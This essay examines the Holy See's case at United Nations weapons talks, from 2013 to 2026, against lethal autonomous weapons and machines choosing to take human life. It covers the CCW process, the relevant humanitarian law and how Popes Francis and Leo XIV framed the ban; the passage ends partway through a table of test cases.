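# The Holy See's case at the United Nations against machines deciding to take human life

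## The weapons, the UN talks and the Holy See's place in them

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in diplomacy alongside states. Since 2013 it has argued in United Nations weapons talks that no machine may decide to kill a human being. Pope Francis made the same claim to G7 leaders in June 2024, and Pope Leo XIV restated it in *Magnifica humanitas*, a teaching letter on artificial intelligence published on 25 May 2026. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which UN diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). They take place in Geneva under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its parties have discussed these weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on binding rules.

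### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. The definition depends on what the weapon does, however simple or advanced its technology. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to protect victims of war, explains the mechanism in full. After activation, the weapon's sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it has therefore chosen a category of target, but cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or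 exactly when and where.

A land mine meets this definition, and so does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980. The Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement. Neither weapon needs artificial intelligence, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs also notes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Armed forces have so far used such weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC worries that those limits are loosening as machine learning lets weapons recognise more kinds of target in more crowded settings.

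A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in the relevant sense, even if it can fly automatically, because a person still chooses what to attack. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine used against Russian vehicles in 2022, can take off and land by itself, but its crew on the ground watches the camera feed, picks the target and releases the munition.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. It applies no force itself. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, according to press reports. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, an article from a civil-society alliance that campaigns on the issue, puts its error rate at about 10 per cent, citing Israeli intelligence officials. The article treats Lavender as part of the rise of killer robots, as do many campaigners.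 The two are legally separate, because the rules on weapons apply to an autonomous weapon, whereas a program that produces a list of names is an input to somebody's decision. The ICRC's position paper does not cover decision-support systems.

Governments have worked on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems for more than a decade. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that there was still no universally accepted one. On 4 September 2026 the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a common description by consensus. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, sets it out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of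 life as the result, without intervention by the system's human operator. It was adopted for the purposes of the talks, is not part of any treaty and is not binding.

The definition's wording has been hard to settle because any weapon it leaves out would also escape the rules that states might later build on it. The provisional text of November 2024 referred to systems that "identify and/or select" targets, while the 2026 text joins identifying, selecting and engaging with "and", which appears to require all three. The phrase about loss of life seems to exclude a gun that could only destroy unmanned missiles, though the ICRC's definition includes such a gun.

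"Selecting" is the most troublesome word. Suppose an operator orders a weapon to search an area for enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon finds one and fires. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that who selected the target depends on where selection begins. If selection includes the operator's choice of vehicle type, no existing weapon selects entirely by itself. If it means only the last step, the machine does all the selecting, but the definition leaves out what the human contributed. Under a draft in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system would still count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

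The September text may also have made the distinction between weapons and decision-support software less clear. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the adopted version requires only that they operate together. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that a sensor or an analytical program in a wider network might now count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply data to one. The group's chair maintained that the change was not substantive. If Sari is right, some targeting software would fall within the scope of the talks, but only where it works together with a weapon that can attack without an operator's intervention. Software whose output goes to a person for approval would remain outside it.

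Soldiers and diplomats describe these differences by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen or approved, as with the TB2. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx works this way, and the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, as with an ordinary land mine.

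The shorthand describes a person's position but leaves out how much time, information or freedom to refuse that person has. An officer who approves a strike recommended by software is in the loop whether she studies the file for an hour or approves it after a few seconds. Many states therefore demand "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on a definition.

### The rules that already govern an attack

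International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Even Russia, which sees no case for new restrictions, accepts this. Its delegate said so in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare the Convention's next conference, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Three of the law's rules matter most for the arguments about machines.

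The principle of distinction requires attackers to fire only at combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a school becomes one only while soldiers are using it, for instance as a barracks. An observer has to infer this use from signs that a general target profile captures badly.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may not flatten a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

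Precaution in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. A commander who means to destroy a bridge might wait until night, when market traffic has stopped. The commander must call off the strike if a bus full of civilians drives onto the bridge and the expected deaths would be excessive.

The ICRC holds that all three rules assume human judgment about a particular situation, and that people cannot hand this judgment to a machine. It concludes that, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, the commander has to assess before activation every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The commander can do this only if there are tight limits on where, for how long and against what the weapon operates.

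Sari disagrees about the timing. He reads the duty to verify as applying to the actual person or object under attack, so a commander cannot fully discharge it when switching the weapon on. The duty remains until that person or object has been identified, which in an autonomous weapon is done by the machine. The proportionality judgment must also come later, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against a target's value without first establishing that the target is lawful. The ICRC would restrict the weapons enough that a human can do all the legal work beforehand, while Sari's analysis calls into question the premise that none of this work may pass to a machine.

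### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Convention, in force since 1983, is a framework whose rules on particular weapons are set out in five protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of new rules prefer the 1995 laser protocol as a precedent because states banned those lasers before armies had used them widely. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an ICRC advocacy paper of June 2026, uses it as the model for a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

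Every five years or so the parties hold a review conference, where they examine how the treaty is working and can add protocols. The Fifth Review Conference, in 2016, created the expert group after three years of informal meetings. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations. It is open to all parties and cannot make law. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the mandate the parties gave it in 2023, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The delegations were to draft what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there would be one. They held thirty days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026.

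The group and the conferences above it decide by consensus. A proposal passes only if no party objects, so a single state can block a decision that every other state wants. The Seventh Review Conference ended in November 2026 with two more years of talks, and the Turkish news outlet Anews observed at the time that wide support does not become agreement under such a rule.

The mere possibility of an objection also shapes what delegations write. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the September text that removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. The removal of ethical considerations matters to the Holy See, whose case is largely ethical. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and is not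 neutral, but Austria's delegate gave a similar account to the preparatory meeting, complaining that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made late changes. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), by contrast, welcomed the outcome as an agreement among all 128 parties.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening treaty negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 are a majority of the Convention's 128 parties, which would have been enough under majority voting.

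Still, the consensus rule keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and a text that Russia, the United States and China have all accepted is worth more in practice than one they ignore. The alternative is to negotiate outside the Convention, as a group of states did when its parties could not agree on a total ban on land mines. Most of the world joined the resulting Ottawa Treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

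### The Holy See's standing and the weight of its texts

The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory it governs. It has its own legal personality, exchanges ambassadors with some 180 states and signs treaties in its own name. It joined the Convention on 22 July 1997 and is a party to all five protocols, so it takes part in the Geneva talks as a High Contracting Party, the treaty's term for a full member. It can propose or object to text as any state can, and in principle could block consensus by itself.

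The Holy See's position in the United Nations itself is weaker because it is not a member state. It has been a permanent observer since 6 April 1964, and a General Assembly resolution of July 2004 specified that it may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate its papers as official documents. It has no vote. Archbishop Celestino Migliore, then its observer in New York, said that this was the Holy See's own choice. When 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons, the Holy See could argue for the text but could not vote for it.

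Catholics give some Holy See statements more weight than others. An encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching to the whole Church and often to a wider public, ranks high. An encyclical is not automatically infallible, but the Second Vatican Council, in its constitution *Lumen gentium* (1964), asked Catholics for a "religious submission of mind and will" to a pope's authentic teaching even when he does not claim infallibility. The Council added that people can judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document he chose, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking.

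By those tests, a speech to politicians, such as the one Francis gave to the G7, counts for less than an encyclical. It can gain weight later if the same pope or his successors repeat the teaching in more solemn form, as Leo XIV did in 2026. A Vatican diplomat's statement in Geneva commits the Holy See as a party to negotiations and makes its aims known to other governments, but its only teaching authority comes from the doctrine it draws on. For the other delegations in Geneva, the order of importance is nearly the reverse, because the diplomat's statement is the text they have to negotiate with. Catholic moral theology also separates a principle from a practical judgment about how to apply it. A Catholic who accepts that no machine may decide to kill is still free to doubt that a new protocol is the best way to prevent it.

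## What the Holy See has asked of the UN talks since 2013

In 2013 the Holy See asked the Convention's parties to start discussing autonomous weapons. By November 2026 it was asking them for a moratorium, a binding treaty, a prohibition on weapons that target people, and a new international organisation for artificial intelligence. Its moral objection stayed much the same while its demands became more specific. But its diplomats have not always described the prohibition they want in the same way.

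### The record from 2013 to 2026

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, first raised the subject on 14 November 2013, at the annual meeting of the Convention's parties. His speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), supported the chair's proposed mandate to begin talks and asked for "great caution" about any further automation of warfare. Most of the speech was about remotely piloted drones. Tomasi feared that their operators had neither the training nor the time to think through a decision to kill, even though the decision was formally theirs.

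He was firmer on 13 May 2014, at the parties' first informal meeting of experts. In his address, published on Vatican Radio's site as *Archbishop Tomasi*, Tomasi (2014) said that well-programmed machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death. He wanted governments to act together before the technology spread, as they had done with blinding lasers. He did not use the word "ban", but the laser protocol he held up as a model bans those weapons.

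The Holy See developed its ethical case in papers for the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016. The 2016 paper was titled *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, so by then prohibition was the declared aim. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* collects the Holy See's UN statements on the subject.

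On 22 November 2018 Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, asked the parties to make a "courageous and enlightened decision" and prohibit the weapons before they became part of ordinary warfare, according to Crux, a Catholic news site. Crux gave the land-mine ban and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples of what he had in mind. Governments negotiated both outside the Convention. On 26 March 2019 Jurkovic asked the expert group how such weapons could ever respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, OC Catholic reported.

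In August 2021 the Holy See warned the expert group that swarms of small "kamikaze" drones might attack the wrong people in a city because they had learned from too few examples (Catholic Review's *Vatican*, 2021). It also warned that a weapon that went on learning might drift towards attacking civilians if that made it more efficient. The wording of the prohibition that the Holy See proposed five years later reflects the same worry about mistaken killing.

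The Sixth Review Conference followed in December 2021, a week after the expert group had failed to agree on a way forward. Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed. According to Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, he wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument, a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime, and an international organisation for artificial intelligence. The Holy See also submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, on how to turn ethical concerns into rules. By the end of the conference, it had made most of the requests it still makes today.

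Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, spoke to the expert group twice in 2024. In March he urged it to prioritize prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons (Vatican News, 2024). On 26 August he began by quoting Pope Francis's appeal to the G7, made between the two speeches, then asked for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium (Balestrero, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024). In New York that autumn, the Holy See Mission endorsed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 and asked states to refrain from developing such weapons until then.

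The Holy See's UN mission, led by Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, told a UN meeting in New York on 22 May 2025 that it "strongly supports" a binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Holy See Mission, 2025). In September, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's equivalent of a foreign minister, raised the matter at the Security Council. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI* quotes him asking for an immediate moratorium and a treaty to keep life-and-death decisions under meaningful human control. He told the council that some uses of technology "cross inviolable boundaries".

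The Holy See intervened three more times before the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. In February Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva negotiating body. He complained that years of stalemate had deprived that body of its purpose, Crux (2026) reported. In September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the pope's secretary of state, told the United Nations that control of these powerful tools must not remain with "a select few". IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) reports that he asked for accountability in the use of autonomous weapons, which is less than a ban. On 30 October Leo XIV asked UN member states to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" at Geneva, according to UNN's *"Machines are tools": Pope Leo calls for AI disarmament* (2026).

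The Holy See's position paper followed on 19 November, during the conference. Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* that the Holy See asked in it for a legally binding agreement and, until there was one, a moratorium. The paper also went into more detail than earlier statements about the kind of human control the Holy See would accept.

### What each demand would require

Governments could adopt a moratorium, or pause, separately or together without waiting for new law, but nothing would oblige them to keep it. The Holy See has usually asked for a pause in both development and use. That goes further than the rules on using weapons in war, because it would apply to laboratories and manufacturers as well as commanders.

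The Holy See has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons in most of its statements since 2021, but its statements differ on what the rules should forbid. Whether rules are binding is separate from what they forbid. Governments could sign a binding treaty that required only careful testing of these weapons, or they could announce a complete ban in a political declaration that no court would enforce.

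| Date | Speaker or text | Moratorium | Binding treaty | What to prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Jurkovic | – | – | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| December 2021 | Putzer | Yes | Yes | – |
| August 2024 | Balestrero | Yes | Yes | Systems incompatible with humanitarian law, with restrictions where appropriate |
| Autumn 2024 | New York mission | States to refrain from development | Yes | Systems without human control or oversight |
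| May 2025 | New York mission | – | Yes | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| September 2025 | Gallagher | Yes | Yes | – |
| February 2026 | Pacho | Yes | – | – |
| November 2026 | Position paper | Yes | Yes | Systems that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties |

A dash means the published text or the report of it does not mention the demand. Jurkovic in 2018 and the New York mission in May 2025 spoke of prohibiting the whole class of weapons, while other statements named only part of it.

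The proposed organisation for artificial intelligence has had less attention than the other demands. Putzer said in 2021 that it should let every state take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The phrase closely follows Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entitles its members to a share in peaceful nuclear technology. This suggests the Holy See had in mind a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

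In November 2026 the Holy See instead described a body to oversee the peaceful use of AI, modelled on the institutions that watch over activities in outer space, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, which republishes a Vatican News summary in Spanish. The main UN committee on outer space is a forum where governments discuss and draft rules, and it has no inspectors. Governments might accept a similar body more easily, but it could do little to detect a state secretly building autonomous weapons.

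### Whether the popes and the position paper ask for the same thing

Francis asked the G7 leaders to reconsider autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". Leo asked for steps towards a ban. In the position paper, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons, but it asked for a "clear and specific prohibition" only on those that "target human beings" or are likely to cause casualties by accident. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the sentence on the prohibition.

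InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), an article from a Spanish Catholic news site, interprets this as a two-stage proposal. States would stop developing and using all the weapons while they negotiated a treaty that would prohibit some and regulate the rest. Balestrero had already spoken this way in August 2024, when he quoted Francis's call for a ban and, a few paragraphs later, asked for "prohibitions and restrictions" that would depend on how far each system conflicted with the law. Watkins's *Holy See* (2024), an article from the Vatican's own news service, presented that speech as a repetition of the papal call. Neither Balestrero nor the news service seems to have thought that the call for a ban conflicted with the request for "prohibitions and restrictions".

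For many weapons, the position paper's prohibition has the same effect as the broader principle Francis stated, which forbids machines to choose to take human life. Neither would prohibit a gun like the Phalanx from shooting at an incoming missile over empty sea, where it targets nobody and is unlikely to kill anyone by accident. Both would prohibit a drone that searches a street for armed men and shoots them.

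It is harder to say whether the Holy See's prohibition covers weapons that attack crewed vehicles. A missile might search for tanks by their shape and heat, and destroy whatever matches. Its target profile describes a machine, but the crew will probably die, and their deaths will not be accidental, so whether the missile "targets human beings" depends on how one reads the phrase. The ICRC, whose recommendations resemble the Holy See's, separates weapons that target people directly from weapons aimed at objects, and would restrict the use of the second kind without banning them all. If the Holy See means the same thing, its prohibition would allow a machine to choose to kill a tank crew, which Francis's principle would forbid.

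The rest of the paper suggests that this reading is too narrow. The Holy See also wrote that decisions involving life and death "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and Payne's account mentions no exception for attacks on vehicles. If a treaty imposed that condition on the weapons it regulated, the missile would not be allowed to select and destroy a crewed tank on its own.

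The popes and the diplomats hold one position, but the diplomatic proposal matches what the popes have said only if both its parts are adopted. Francis and Leo named the goal, and the position paper divides it into a prohibition that negotiators can define and a requirement of human control over all other weapons. A government that accepted the prohibition but wrote a weak control rule for other weapons could say that it had met the Holy See's most quoted demand while permitting some of the killing that the popes want to rule out.

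### Support for a treaty and the result of November 2026

Most governments want new rules of some kind. The General Assembly resolution of October 2026 had the support of 163 states. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the only five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The remaining 25 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote.

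The count in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, is a poor measure of support for what the Holy See wants. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, which a state can favour without wanting the instrument to be binding or to contain a ban. Human Rights Watch's count of 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations is a better guide to firm support, though even those states may disagree with the Holy See about what a treaty should prohibit.

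Russia and the United States were the most important opponents. Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called prohibitions premature shortly before the conference and wanted to settle organisational matters first, according to HeadTopics' *UN Geneva Conference Deliberates on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Regulations* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. In January, weeks before Pacho appealed for a moratorium, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning, tactics and experiments.

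The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference open negotiations on a legally binding agreement. The proposal failed, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

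The parties agreed to two more years of work to "elaborate" an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop the text and recommend what legal force it should have. The group could recommend a binding protocol. It has thus moved from listing possible elements to drafting the instrument, though no government has promised that the result will be law.

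Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Holy See gained little, since the parties adopted neither a moratorium nor a prohibition and postponed the question of a treaty's legal force to 2028. As a party, the Holy See could have blocked the decision by objecting, but it let the new mandate pass.

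### The objection that restraint helps worse adversaries

The governments that resist a treaty argue, among other things, that early restrictions would give their rivals a technological advantage. If a democracy gives up autonomous weapons and its enemy does not, the enemy may identify and strike targets faster, and win. The people the democracy meant to protect by its restraint would then be at the mercy of a less scrupulous army. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about a commander's conscience. Leaders who abstain from an available option to stay morally safe may accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided, so that "restraint itself becomes ethically costly".

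Craig Albert, who teaches security studies at Augusta University in the United States, made a Catholic version of the argument six weeks after the encyclical appeared. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) begins from premises that Leo would accept. Every person is made in the image of God, and a just society protects the innocent and the vulnerable. But wars continue, Albert writes, and authoritarian states and armed groups are developing military AI without ethical limits. He argues that democracies that refused to develop it would risk falling behind people who do not respect human dignity at all, and that the vulnerable would suffer as a result.

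Albert adds that AI might reduce the harm of war. Software could identify targets more accurately, detect when civilians have moved close to one, and better estimate the damage of a strike, which would allow smaller and more precise attacks. He concedes that there is not enough evidence that AI has these effects, and that the recent wars in Iran and Gaza support the pope's warnings.

His conclusion is narrower than the usual objection. He agrees with Leo that machines should not replace people in lethal decisions and that nobody should use fully autonomous weapons. But he defends other kinds of military AI, especially systems that assist human decisions, and rejects Leo's statement that just war theory is outdated. He also wants binding law, preferably international, with five safeguards: meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review and democratic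 oversight. He is not satisfied with existing American policy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what level is appropriate.

Albert therefore disagrees mostly with the encyclical's wider reserve about AI in war rather than with what the Holy See has asked for in Geneva. A moratorium on autonomous weapons would not stop an army from using software to look for civilians near a target. There is also a tension in his position. If the danger of falling behind justifies military AI in general, it ought to count in favour of fully autonomous weapons too, at least when an enemy has them. Albert nevertheless rules them out and would have democracies keep to strict limits among themselves even if authoritarian states refused, so he seems to accept that some things are wrong whatever the other side does.

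This is close to the Holy See's own moral reply. In its August 2021 statement, it told the expert group that the end does not justify the means. If it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill, an enemy's willingness to do so does not make it right, and a state should accept the loss of military advantage. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks the wrongness depends on results.

In 2014, Tomasi answered the argument that "if we don't develop this technology, someone else will" by pointing out that new weapons, from the crossbow to the drone, had given their inventors only a temporary lead. He thought that small states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons by themselves, but that they could copy them without much difficulty once a large state had built them. Before the 2026 conference, the UN human rights office similarly warned that autonomous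 weapons that target people would become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless governments prohibited them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

Tomasi's argument shows that a country which builds the weapons will probably have to face them later. It does not show that a country loses nothing by abstaining, because a temporary lead can still decide a war. The position paper adds that opposing algorithms could react to one another in ways nobody foresaw and set off a rapid escalation that neither government wanted, a danger that grows when both sides have the weapons. Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, similarly argues that a winner-takes-all race would be very expensive and could make future conflicts more likely, whereas diplomacy now might establish safeguards.

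These are good reasons for all the major powers to stop together, but weaker reasons for one of them to stop alone. The treaty the Holy See wants would, if Russia, China and the United States all joined, restrain each country's rivals as well as itself. The moratorium it wants before any treaty exists would depend on trust and be hard to verify, because a software change could allow a drone that now needs an operator's approval to attack by itself. Of the Holy See's proposals, the organisation for artificial intelligence comes closest to dealing with this problem, but only if governments gave it powers of inspection that its outer-space model lacks.

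### How far the Holy See has influenced the talks

The Holy See has taken part in these talks from the start, and most governments now support the call for negotiations that it has made since 2021. It is unclear how much it persuaded them, because many states, the ICRC, two UN offices and a large civil-society campaign were asking for much the same thing over the same period. The ICRC may well have influenced the Holy See's wording of the prohibition. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others. The Holy See's proposal of November 2026 is very similar.

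The Holy See's effect on public attention is easier to see. On the opening day of the conference, Hürriyet Daily News carried an AFP report that named Leo XIV beside Guterres among those who warn against giving machines power over life and death. Albert, a security scholar, wrote a long public response to the encyclical, saying it had left him uneasy about his own conclusions. The Holy See needs to reach readers like him, though he does not decide any government's policy.

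The talks themselves provide better evidence of the limits of the Holy See's influence. In August 2024 Balestrero told the expert group that it was fundamentally important to keep human dignity and ethical considerations at the centre of its work. Two years later Russia, the United States and others had the references to ethics removed from the group's text. Russia and the United States then voted against the General Assembly's resolution.

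## The sentence "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being"

Pope Francis spoke about artificial intelligence to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, on 14 June 2024 in southern Italy. Only a short passage of the speech was about weapons. According to Catholic World Report's *Pope Francis at G7*, he urged the leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons and said that this would start from a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He went on, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

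The leaders addressed a different point. PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit* reports that they recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged states to comply with international law. A government could do all of this and still let a machine choose whom to kill, as long as its attacks were lawful.

### Machines choose, people decide

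The Sunday Examiner's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* reports that Francis read out only part of his five pages because of a time limit, but that the full text went into the official record. In that text he said that machines make technical choices among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. A navigation app makes this kind of choice when it compares three routes and displays the quickest. People can also decide, which for Francis requires a practical evaluation of what is at stake. He connected deciding with phronesis, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

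One of Francis's examples was software that helps judges decide whether to grant prisoners house arrest. The program estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, using categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison. The estimate may be accurate, but the judge still has to decide what to do with this prisoner, who may have changed. Francis said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", as quoted in the United States bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024).

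In the sentence about killing, Francis used "choose", his word for something that machines can do. A drone that compares the shapes in a camera image with a stored profile and fires at the best match has, in his sense, chosen to take a life without deciding to. If he had said "decide", he would have forbidden something that, on his own account, no machine can do. UNN, relaying an article in The Verge, lost this distinction when it reported him as saying that no machine should ever "decide to take a human life".

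### How Leo XIV restated it

Leo XIV gave the claim the authority of an encyclical. In paragraph 200 of *Magnifica humanitas* he wrote that a decision about lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes" and must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) treats this as a continuation of the Church's long-held position. In substance it is, but Francis had spoken of what a machine should not do, whereas Leo wrote about a decision that people might delegate.

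The word "opaque" also widens the rule to cover an officer who approves an attack without being able to find out why the software proposed it, even though the approval was not automatic. According to the USCCB summary of paragraph 200, a person must also always be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility, and the international community must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

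In his message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2025, Leo had already blamed political and military leaders for increasingly shirking responsibility by leaving decisions about life and death to machines, according to News Ghana's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Delegating Military Decisions to Artificial Intelligence*. On 28 August 2026 he said that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". Aleteia's *Leo XIV warns decisions “are being entrusted to machines”* (2026) notes that he was speaking to scholars of public administration, so he probably had more than weapons in mind.

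Leo XIV's fullest statement after the encyclical came on 30 October 2026, when the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, brought AI experts to Rome. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he recalled Francis's speech to the G7 and paraphrased its best-known sentence, saying that one should never entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. He then offered five considerations, two of which concern that sentence.

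The first is that machines are tools, not persons. Leo opposed giving them legal personality because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity", in the English quoted by Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He also said that people must never delegate decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force, citing paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical.

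To illustrate his point about delegation, the pope said that a person put on a list of suspects or entered in a border-control database may become a mere piece of data. The official Italian text has "list of suspects", but *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, published in the American newsletter Letters from Leo, has "target list". A list of suspects may lead only to questioning, while a target list names people to attack. In either version, the pope was worried about something that happens well before anyone fires a weapon.

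### Three readings of the sentence

Francis's sentence has at least three possible readings. On the delegation reading, a machine cannot truly choose to kill, because it cannot decide anything, and the wrong lies with the people who let its output replace their own decision. On the selection reading, a machine must not determine which person dies, whoever carries out the killing. On the last-step reading, a machine must not take the last step in a killing, such as releasing the bomb.

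The sentence still has a purpose on the delegation reading, even though machines cannot do what it forbids them to do. Francis was talking to heads of government, and the rule is for them. They can build a system in which nobody makes a decision between the machine's technical choice and a person's death.

Leo's texts support the delegation reading most clearly. "Delegated" and "entrusted" describe things that people do, and in the peace message he said which people he meant. The selection reading also has good evidence. Francis uses "choose" in a technical sense, to mean picking one possibility out of several, and Leo's example of the list is about how a person comes to be picked. The two readings are compatible, because people do wrong by delegating the decision about who is to die.

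The reading that the sentence covers only the last step has little support. Both popes wrote about choices and decisions rather than the physical operation of a weapon. A rule about the final operation alone would also be easy to satisfy, because an army could let a program pick every target as long as a soldier pressed the button each time.

### Five test cases

The readings give different results when applied to actual weapons. The Holy See has commented directly on only some of these cases, so most of the results below are inferences from the popes' words.

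| Case | Delegation reading | Selection reading | Last-step reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Homing missile that a person has aimed at a target | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ship's automatic defence firing on a crewed aircraft | Forbidden, unless a person has decided about that aircraft | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
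| Target list that a person approves | Depends on whether the person really decides | Forbidden if the software in effect settles who dies | Allowed, if a person fires |

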